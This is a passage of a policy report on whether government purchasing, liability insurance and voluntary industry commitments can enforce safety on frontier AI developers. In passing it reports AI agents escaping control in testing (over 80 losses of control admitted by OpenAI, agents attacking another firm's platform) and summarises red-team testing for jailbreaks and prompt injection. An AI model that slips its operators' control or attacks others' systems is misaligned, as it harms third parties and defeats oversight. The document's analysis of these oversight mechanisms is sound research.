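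Vendors were good at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks, but 22 got the lowest score on training data. One vendor described its training data only as "collected with proprietary methods". More than half reported no performance results, and none reported results on a public dataset that buyers could use to compare products. Many vendors left the box for a responsible AI strategy blank or gave a broken link. The sample is small, and it probably makes vendors look better than they are because it leaves out those that refused to fill in the form.

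Some of this was marketing, or fear that competitors would get the answers through public records requests. But many vendors build on models from companies such as OpenAI and said they couldn't see how those models had been trained. Every vendor interviewed had 200 employees or fewer, so the questionnaire was reaching companies that package frontier models, not the developers that make them. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation, but advise cities not to rely on it as a technical evaluation.

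### How much leverage public buyers have

The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that AI vendors must meet California's standard or lose a market they can't afford to leave. That is plausible for a small company selling permit software but much less so for a frontier developer.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable total for what states, cities and universities spend on AI, but one large contract gives a sense of scale. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months to give ChatGPT to more than half a million students and staff. That is about $11 million a year, or less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's revenue of roughly $13 billion that year. Fifty deals of that size, one for each state, would have brought in a little over 4 percent. OpenAI would hardly have changed how it trains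 models to keep one such contract, though it would have noticed losing all fifty.

Public customers may be worth more to developers than the revenue they bring in. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, which makes sense only if they valued the customers for something other than the fee. Students who learn to use one company's product may also keep using it at work.

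Agencies can gain leverage by buying together. In a cooperative contract, one agency negotiates and others join on the same terms. The coalition keeps a shared collection of these contracts in Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub*. A good clause can spread this way without further negotiation, but so can a contract with no safety clause. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that some AI contracts last a decade or more, and wants states to require vendor fact sheets before awarding or renewing a contract.

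Resellers further weaken the connection between buyers and developers. Public agencies buy much of their software from companies such as Carahsoft, which sell other firms' products. The reseller signs the state's terms, which the developer may never have agreed to. A clause reaches the developer only if each company in the chain must impose it on its own supplier. Vendors may also refuse some terms. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

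The clearest recent case of city buyers changing a vendor's behaviour involves Flock Safety, whose cameras use AI to read licence plates and identify cars. In 2025 Austin let its contract lapse and Evanston, Illinois, ended its own, largely over fears that immigration authorities were using the data. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal homeland security agencies and restricted some searches. Illinois officials were also investigating, so the changes can't be credited to buyers alone. Flock also had a lot to lose, because it sells mainly to police departments and local governments. No frontier developer is known to have changed a model because a state or city threatened to stop buying it.

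Even the federal government has found it hard to set rules as a buyer. According to Bloomberg Government, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses, and the dispute went to court. Newsom's order, partly a response, lets California's chief information security officer review such labels and, if one looks improper, help departments keep buying from the labelled company.

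The federal government is also using its position as a buyer, but to push in the opposite direction. In spring 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, drafted a clause giving the government the right to use AI systems for "any lawful government purpose". The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explains that under the clause a system also "must not refuse" certain work because of the contractor's own policies. Some of those policies are safety measures. If the clause is adopted, a developer with both federal and Californian customers might face one buyer that wants fewer refusals and another that wants more safeguards.

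### What became of California's order

Lawyers did not expect much from N-5-26. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called it "legally modest in its ambition". The certifications "may" become part of state contracting, and the order doesn't tell agencies to reopen existing contracts, as Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) points out. The governor's office, in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), described an order to "explore" stronger standards.

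The 120 days set by California's Executive Order N-5-26 ended on 28 July. NationGraph's *California’s AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* (2026) counted nine AI tenders in the state in the 30 days to 27 August, about three times the usual number, and attributed the increase to the order. This is weak evidence of the order's effect because the number is small and the tenders came from bodies such as sewer systems and housing authorities, while the order binds state agencies. The tenders also don't show that the state adopted any certifications. Newsom's next AI order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), lists what the administration did in response to a 2023 purchasing order, but no results for N-5-26.

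The same document mentions a law that could help buyers more. Newsom signed it in September, and under it California will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks and will regulate AI auditors. A city can't judge a frontier model itself, but it could require a report from a certified reviewer, much as agencies already ask for security certificates. In November the governor's office announced further steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If those standards take effect, a buyer could make compliance a term of the contract.

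### What happened when a city had to enforce an AI rule

The best evidence on whether cities can enforce AI rules comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates employers instead of using the city's purchasing power. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify applicants. The audit must include impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500.

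For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the audit summaries and applicant notices that the law requires. The students found 18 summaries and 13 notices. The 373 employers without a summary may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that broke the law from one that the law doesn't cover, which is the study's main finding and the reason for its title.

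The city's own enforcement was little better. A December 2025 audit by New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

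Purchasing would avoid some of these problems. A city knows who its vendors are, and a vendor can't decide that the contract doesn't apply. The city can also withhold payment, which is a more serious threat than a $500 fine. But someone still has to check the documents for omissions. If New York, with the largest city government in the country, missed most of the problems on 32 websites, a small town is unlikely to catch a vendor that changes its model without saying so.

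### When a buyer counts as a regulator

The market participant doctrine began as an exception to the dormant Commerce Clause. A state that buys or sells in a market can choose its trading partners much as a private company would, even where a law imposing the same choice on others would be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to federal preemption in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A Massachusetts authority cleaning up the harbour had required its contractors to accept a labour agreement that ruled out strikes. Although federal labour law would have stopped the state from imposing such an agreement on private projects, the Court unanimously allowed this one because a private owner could have set the same condition to get the job finished.

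The market participant doctrine does not protect a state that uses its spending to punish companies. In *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986), the state refused to buy from any company found to have violated federal labour law three times within five years. The Court unanimously struck the rule down because it served to add a state penalty to those already in federal law, not to get Wisconsin better goods.

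*Crosby* (2000) shows that federal policy can also defeat a purchasing rule. Massachusetts sharply restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. The Court unanimously held that the Massachusetts law interfered with the federal plan, even though it governed only the state's own spending.

Lower courts have turned these cases into a rough test. In *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999), a federal appeals court asked whether a rule reflected the government's own interest in buying efficiently, and whether it was narrow enough to show that the government wasn't trying to set general policy.

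If San José were buying a chatbot that runs on a frontier model, it could require that the model had been independently tested for whether it helps with weapons. That requirement is very likely lawful because it concerns the product itself. The city could instead refuse to deal for three years with any developer that has lost control of an AI agent anywhere. This would exclude OpenAI, which has admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing. San José could argue that a company whose agents attacked another firm's platform might also put the city's systems at risk. But a fixed ban that applies whatever the city is buying looks a lot like Wisconsin's.

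If the ban lost the doctrine's protection, a challenger would still have to show that it violated a law. Wisconsin's rule conflicted with a detailed federal labour statute, and Congress has passed nothing comparable on frontier safety. After the pork case, the dormant Commerce Clause would be hard to use against an even-handed rule. San José faces a more immediate risk from California's SB 53, which bars local rules about catastrophic risk and would probably void the ban if a court decided that it was regulation. That bar would not apply to a state agency.

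All this could change if Congress acts, since the FRONTIER Act's exemption for state purchasing might not cover cities. California's order could also run into *Gould*. It calls for reforms to keep state bodies from contracting with companies that a court has found "unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties". A company would have a good argument under *Gould* if the finding came under a federal statute with its own penalties, but a much weaker one if it came under Californian law.

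Vendors also have free speech rights. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that a county could not end a contract because the contractor had criticised the county, so a city that dropped a developer for lobbying against SB 53 would probably lose in court.

### What would show that purchasing works

A lost contract or a special product for governments would reveal little by itself about whether buyers can set rules. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell separate government versions of their chatbots, so they can meet a demand about data storage or access controls without changing the product for other customers. The same divisibility problem limits the California effect. A demand about how a developer tests the underlying model is much harder to confine to one customer. But the further a clause reaches beyond the product into the developer's general conduct, the weaker its protection under *Boston Harbor*.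 The best target is probably the model inside the product, because the buyer is entitled to ask about it and private customers use it too.

Good evidence that public buyers can set rules would be a change that a buyer demanded, no statute required, and the developer then extended to its private customers. For example, the developer might publish a test result it had previously kept private, or add an incident-notice clause from a state contract to its standard business terms. The timing would matter, because developers change their policies often and for many reasons.

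California's certifications are the obvious test of public buyers' influence. If the state adopts them with a question about catastrophic risk, and a private hospital in Ohio can get the same signed answer from OpenAI or Google, public buyers will have achieved something that SB 53 has not. If the certifications stay limited to bias, illegal content and civil rights, or are never adopted, purchasing will remain mainly a way for governments to protect themselves from bad software.

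## Whether insurers can require safety

An insurer has a better reason than a city to check on an AI company it covers, because the insurer pays when something goes wrong. Most business policies last only a year, so the insurer can reassess the company at each renewal and refuse to renew. Supporters of private oversight hope this will put duties on developers that no legislature can repeal. But so far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by declining to cover it.

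### How an insurer can act as a regulator

When a warehouse owner applies for fire insurance, the insurer asks about the wiring and the goods inside, and may reject the application. It charges less for a building with sprinklers, or refuses to cover one without them. It may send an engineer to inspect the building. The owner bears the first part of any loss, and the insurer may not pay at all if the owner had switched off the sprinklers. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff (2013) study the similar tools that liability insurers use against two problems: risky customers are the most eager to buy cover (adverse selection), and customers take less care once somebody else will pay (moral hazard).

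In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers could regulate safety better than government because they are better at collecting the information that safety standards depend on. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they add that insurers have a stronger motive, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, while nobody pays government regulators for performance.

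Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, argued in 2022 that this hope is misleading. They accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard but doubt that insurers often do much more. An insurer that pays for strict inspections may lose customers to a rival that skips them. It can also profit from a dangerous customer by charging enough, so it needs to know the risk but may not want to reduce it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists failures from this literature, including insurers that underpriced risks to win market share and others that encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

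Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the article. He thinks insurance can reduce harm on balance, but only when insurers' pressure for safety outweighs the carelessness that cover encourages. He sees little potential for this in product accidents, because customers already punish a company whose product hurts them. He sees much more in catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, because they can't take their business elsewhere. Most of the harms that the frontier laws address are of that kind, but the AI insurance on sale today mainly covers product failures.

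### Exclusions came first

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance against claims for injury and property damage. Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced its first exclusions for generative AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that insurers can choose whether to use them.

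Verisk's broadest generative AI exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation, according to the company's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A second form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to product liability policies. The definition of generative AI includes any model trained on data that can "create content or responses", as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so every frontier model qualifies. The excluded losses include death, injury and property damage, which the state laws count as catastrophic when they are large enough.

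The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked state regulators for permission to use their own exclusions for AI liabilities. Berkley's exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

It's hard to tell how far the exclusions have spread. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies AI evidence to underwriters, thinks insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). The law firm Fenwick also finds exclusions more common than explicit cover. But a think tank report in September found that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). These accounts are compatible if the exclusions are growing from a low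 base.

An insurance exclusion for AI does not by itself make models safer. A hospital that loses its AI cover may stop using chatbots or use them uninsured. It might, however, ask its vendor to promise to pay for any claims. Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no cap, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). If customers shifted enough risk back up the supply chain to developers this way, exclusions would give developers a reason to take more care. But the industry's best-known indemnities concern copyright, and a stranger injured by a model has no contract to claim under.

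### What the new AI policies cover

A smaller group of firms sells cover written for AI. The best available overview, on the trade site AgentInsured (2026), is unsigned and should be treated with some caution. It recommends Munich Re, Armilla and tailor-made programmes at Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because they offer higher coverage limits.

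| Seller | What the cover is for | What happens before cover starts |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | AI that performs worse than its provider promised | Munich Re reviews the system |
| Armilla, with capital from Lloyd's | Liability when an AI system fails | Armilla tests the system; it rejects medical diagnostics and mental health uses |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | The agent earns AIUC-1 certification |

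AgentInsured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* describes how Armilla refuses some applicants, which is the simplest form of screening. AIUC goes further by requiring its customers to meet a safety standard that it wrote. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make a company take particular precautions before it gets a certificate.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that act on a company's behalf, for instance by answering customers or changing their bookings. Its six principles are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. An outside auditor examines the company's policies, controls and technical safeguards. Testers also attack the agent with thousands of simulations every quarter, according to LRQA, an assurance firm that partners with AIUC. They try to get it to break its rules (jailbreaks), follow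 instructions hidden in material it reads (prompt injection), and make things up. This testing is closer to an inspection of the working product than anything in the public purchasing documents.

Early adopters of AIUC-1 include the office automation company UiPath, the customer service company Intercom, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million voice agents, and the company credits the certification with persuading "leading insurers" to cover them, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. None of the three is a frontier developer. The standard's society principle includes guardrails against cyberattacks and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the certificate covers one company's agent, which often runs on another company's model, so it provides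 little evidence of whether the model's developer protects the weights or controls the models it uses internally.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make available. Credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated, gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that, unlike the rating agencies, they would lose money on a bad agent they had certified. That is a fair answer if AIUC keeps a large share of the risk, but a much weaker one if it mostly passes the risk to other insurers and earns its income from certification.

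### Who covers the developers

No insurer seems to have announced a policy that covers a frontier developer for catastrophic harm. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that a single insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning appeared in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Lawyers list every risk they can think of in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely such a loss is, but it is better evidence about the insurance,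 since Anthropic knows what it has bought.

Known coverage limits are small. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting money aside or creating a *captive*, an insurer owned by the business it covers. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so the company had to pay part of it itself.

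Self-insurance is sensible for a rich company, but it leaves no independent insurer to enforce the policy's conditions. A captive insurer can charge its parent company a premium and write conditions into the policy, but it won't cancel the policy when the parent breaks them.

### A $50 million policy against a $1 billion loss

AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million. Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets buys that much, and one of its models then causes a $1 billion loss, the damage threshold in the state laws. The insurer pays $50 million, the developer pays its $200 million and goes bankrupt, and the victims don't recover the other $750 million. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have.

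The shortfall also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It prevents $8 million of expected loss a year, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose only its $200 million, so the safeguard is worth $1.6 million a year to it. The insurer saves $400,000 in expected claims and could cut the premium by at most that much. Their combined gain is only $2 million, so a developer thinking only about money would skip the safeguard. For the safeguard to pay for itself, the two would need $625 million at stake, which means a policy of $425 million.

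The leading developers can pay larger judgments. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it could pay a $1 billion judgment from cash and has the full $8 million incentive to buy the safeguard. The problem returns when losses exceed its cash, as they could in a pandemic that costs trillions. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so it may not have that cash in a few years.

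Even a rich company has the full incentive to prevent harm only if it expects to pay for the damage. Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that the developer was careless and that its model made a difference to the harm, often when a criminal has acted in between. If Anthropic expected to win half of such cases, the safeguard would save it $4 million, less than it costs. Insurers can't close that gap, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes.

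### Why the premium is a guess

Car insurers can set a price for covering careless drivers because millions of drivers have accidents every year, but nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe of the kind the state laws define. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, the data show with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. If the main developers have together built and run frontier models for 30 company-years, the record is compatible with any yearly chance of catastrophe per company from almost zero to about 10 percent.

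An insurer's expected payout on the $50 million policy is then between almost nothing and $5 million a year. On $1 billion of cover, the top of the range is $100 million. Even this range is too precise, because those 30 years mostly involved weaker models than the ones an insurer would cover next year. The data also can't show whether a safeguard works, since it would take hundreds of company-years to tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.2 percent one. An insurer that can't tell them apart will charge companies the same premium with or without the safeguard, so the premium gives them no reason to buy it.

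Insurers have other ways to set a price. When they began covering nuclear plants in the 1950s, they had no record of reactor accidents and relied on engineers' estimates. They could also learn from near misses, such as the more than 80 losses of control in testing that OpenAI has admitted. But the incident reports that developers send to the three states are confidential, so an insurer would have to get the details from the developer. Public summaries of the Illinois audits may help from 2028.

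Correlated losses are harder to insure. A warehouse fire in Ohio doesn't start one in Texas, so premiums from many owners can pay for a few fires. But a flaw in one widely used AI model could hurt thousands of businesses on the same day.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, the closest recent precedent, began with a legal duty to tell people about data breaches. California's 2003 law imposed that duty on companies, and other states copied it, which gave companies a new and fairly predictable cost to insure.

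For years cyber insurance did little to improve security. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined policies that American insurers had filed with state regulators and reported in 2019 that pricing varied widely. Many insurers charged a flat rate or adjusted mainly for a customer's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones considered the customer's security controls. Some admitted that they had too little data for normal actuarial methods. Insurers also tended to bring in lawyers after a breach, and the lawyers often kept investigators' findings out of writing so that plaintiffs couldn't get them. This made sense for each claim but left insurers with less to learn from.

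Ransomware claims surged around 2020. Insurers raised prices steeply, with American premiums more than doubling in the worst year. They also cut coverage limits and began to require multi-factor authentication, tested backups and software that detects intruders. Some enforced the new terms. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, accusing the company of misstating its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to give the policy up. No law made insurers do this, so it is the best evidence that insurance can create a security duty by itself.

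Most of the differences between ransomware and frontier AI make safety harder for insurers to require in AI. Ransomware hits the policyholder, which loses its own files and business, so it has reasons to accept the insurer's conditions. Ransomware attacks are also frequent enough that insurers could see within a year or two which precautions went with fewer claims. Insurers tightened their terms only after heavy losses, and with a catastrophic risk, waiting for heavy losses defeats the purpose. Kenneally warns, according to Hinton, that the mistakes made with ransomware may be repeated with AI, and says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally sells an alternative, so the exact number deserves some doubt.

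### How Congress made nuclear insurance compulsory

In the 1950s, electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without protection from ruinous lawsuits, and no insurer would cover the worst accident alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy as much insurance as the private market offered, which at the time was $60 million from pools of insurers. The government promised $500 million on top and capped liability at the combined amount. Congress later made the industry responsible for the government's share. Operators now carry $500 million of private cover per site. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator has to pay up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused it. The two layers total about $16 billion.

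This scheme solved several problems that frontier AI still has. The cover is large, insurance pools share it, and operators have to buy it. For the most serious accidents, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Operators have reason to watch one another because each may have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million in claims and costs.

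It is much less clear that the insurance made plants safer. The federal government licenses every reactor and keeps inspectors on site, so nobody can separate the insurers' effect from the regulator's. Critics also regard the liability cap as a subsidy, since operators don't pay for damage above $16 billion. An AI pool would also be smaller. Seven developers each promising $166 million would raise under $1.2 billion, barely above the state laws' threshold. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise more than $2 billion, which Anthropic could afford but a company with $600 million in revenue could not.

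### Mandates and government backstops

Trout wants lawmakers to make a few leading developers insure against the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude. The mandate would bar pure captives and encourage a specialised insurer to form, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A mutual with a handful of members could afford expert staff, and no rival could undercut it with laxer terms. Trout thinks a broad mandate for modest cover across the industry would do worse. He also favours no-fault liability, under which victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

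One objection he considers is pricing. A required premium that is badly wrong would either subsidise reckless developers or punish careful ones. Insurers might also refuse to sell the cover at any price, and the mandate would then amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for. Another objection is that a mandate could crowd out direct regulation, because legislators could say that insurers were dealing with the problem. A further weakness is that the mutual would be owned by the developers it is supposed to discipline, and a small developer might need its competitors' permission to operate. Separate insurers that agreed on common terms would risk antitrust threats like those that helped break up the insurers' net-zero alliance.

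A government backstop would deal with the risk that nobody sells the cover. Congress created one for terrorism in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to start excluding it. The law made insurers offer terrorism cover to businesses and committed the government to paying most of the losses above a threshold. A similar law for AI could bring insurers into the market, but an insurer that bears only the first few hundred million dollars has little reason to worry about a loss of a hundred billion. A backstop that charged developers by risk would keep some of the incentive for safety, though the government would then lack the same data as insurers.

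The political demand for a backstop may come from people who care more about sales than safety. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy interventions to build an insurance market that would be "an accelerator, not a brake". That is a reasonable goal for hospitals and small firms that want to use chatbots, but when a developer is about to release a dangerous model, an insurer is useful mainly if it can slow or stop the release.

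### Insurance without a law behind it

Insurance can create safety duties without a mandate, but only where the policyholder already stands to lose something. Ransomware victims lose their own data, and a company that sells voice agents without a certificate loses customers who want one. Law still plays a background role in both cases, through breach notification rules and ordinary contract claims. The victims of an engineered pathogen would have no contract with the AI developer and could not easily sue it. Unless a rule makes the developer pay them, its insurer would not expect claims from them and would have no reason to ask about pathogens.

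The three frontier laws don't provide that rule. They don't require insurance or give accident victims a right to sue, and they cap fines at $3 million. Many states also restrict insurance for fines, so those penalties give insurers little basis for requiring safety measures.

States could change this without federal action, because Congress has left most insurance regulation to them since 1945. Their regulators already review the standard exclusions that insurers ask to use, although large companies often buy from specialist "surplus lines" insurers that are exempt from most of this review. A legislature could also make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, or require proof of insurance before they sell a frontier model in the state, much as most states require drivers to be insured. The FRONTIER Act's July text would bar new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports,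 but it doesn't mention insurance, so a plain requirement to carry insurance would probably fall outside the ban.

A state would have to decide whether a developer could meet such a requirement by showing that it has enough money of its own. If so, Anthropic and Google would qualify at once, and no insurer would examine their models. Otherwise they would need to buy $1 billion of cover, which nobody currently sells them.

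## Whether industry bodies keep their own commitments

The leading AI developers have made safety promises that go beyond what any state requires. They have told governments that they won't release a model they can't make safe, published their own limits, and founded a body that shares warnings about new dangers. But they can rewrite most of these promises when they like, and since early 2025 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made their promises depend partly on what rivals do.

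### What the companies have signed up to

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's membership criteria require applicants to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and to help fund the Forum for at least three years. Member companies supply its board and funding. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025), or about two hours of OpenAI's revenue that year.

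The Forum mostly writes guidance, for instance on when a model's biological knowledge calls for extra safeguards. It also manages a $12 million research fund, and one grantee built a 322-question test of whether a model can help with laboratory work on viruses. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the Forum's latest product, a draft method for rating jailbreaks that enable hacking. Assessors score how much hacking capability a jailbreak unlocks and how easily an attacker could find and use it.

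In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but gave no numbers. Some of the sharing also protects revenue. According to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to detect users, especially in China, who build cheap imitations of their models. The Forum's brief on *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats sharing among members and reporting to a regulator as separate tools with separate purposes.

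Companies made a stronger promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty of them eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which oblige each company to publish a safety framework and to set in advance the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company can't keep a model's risks below that level, it must "not develop or deploy" the model. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025. Nine months later, eight of the twenty had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

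Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Anthropic is certified. An outside certifier checks that the company has procedures for finding and handling risks, returns every year, and can withdraw the certificate. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

| Promise | Who can detect a breach | What follows |
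|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum membership | Other members and the Forum's small staff | No published penalty; at most, loss of membership |
| Seoul commitments | Anyone, if a framework is missing; mostly company staff otherwise | Criticism |
| Company safety framework | Company staff; outsiders, where the company promised to publish something | Criticism, and possibly a fine under state law |
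| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier that the company hires | Loss of the certificate |

### How well companies have kept their word

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House negotiated from 2023, including testing before release, watermarking and securing model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 scoring zero.

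A zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had protected its weights. It doesn't prove that the weights were unprotected, because the rubric counts only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The study faults the design of the commitments, since the White House created no way to monitor them.

The six Forum members took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. This may be the most favourable figure for the Forum, but it is weak evidence that membership improves conduct, because the members include the richest companies in the field and the Forum admits only companies that can already show a safety record.

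The Seoul commitments probably prompted some companies to write frameworks. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them that year (*International AI Safety Report 2025*). But a company can publish a framework that is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would have reached only 52 percent.

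Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they find that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them, so a low count of broken promises would be weak evidence of compliance. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project in early 2026 was over this kind of vagueness.

The clearest breaches are missed deadlines and missing documents. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a revised one within three months, and released it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, which followed some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google argued that the early release was experimental. Neither company faced a penalty.

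AI companies are still making new pledges. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Promises that now depend on rivals

Google DeepMind was the first of the three to add a condition. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption may depend on whether similar companies do the same. OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a revised Preparedness Framework, under which it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment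 publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's change was the most striking because the company had promised the most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy on 24 February with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic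 also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The new policy now requires Anthropic to write Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and will match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard works better and costs about the same. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Anthropic did give up a promise about future ones, including a very high level of security for model weights, which the policy now only recommends to the industry as a whole. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

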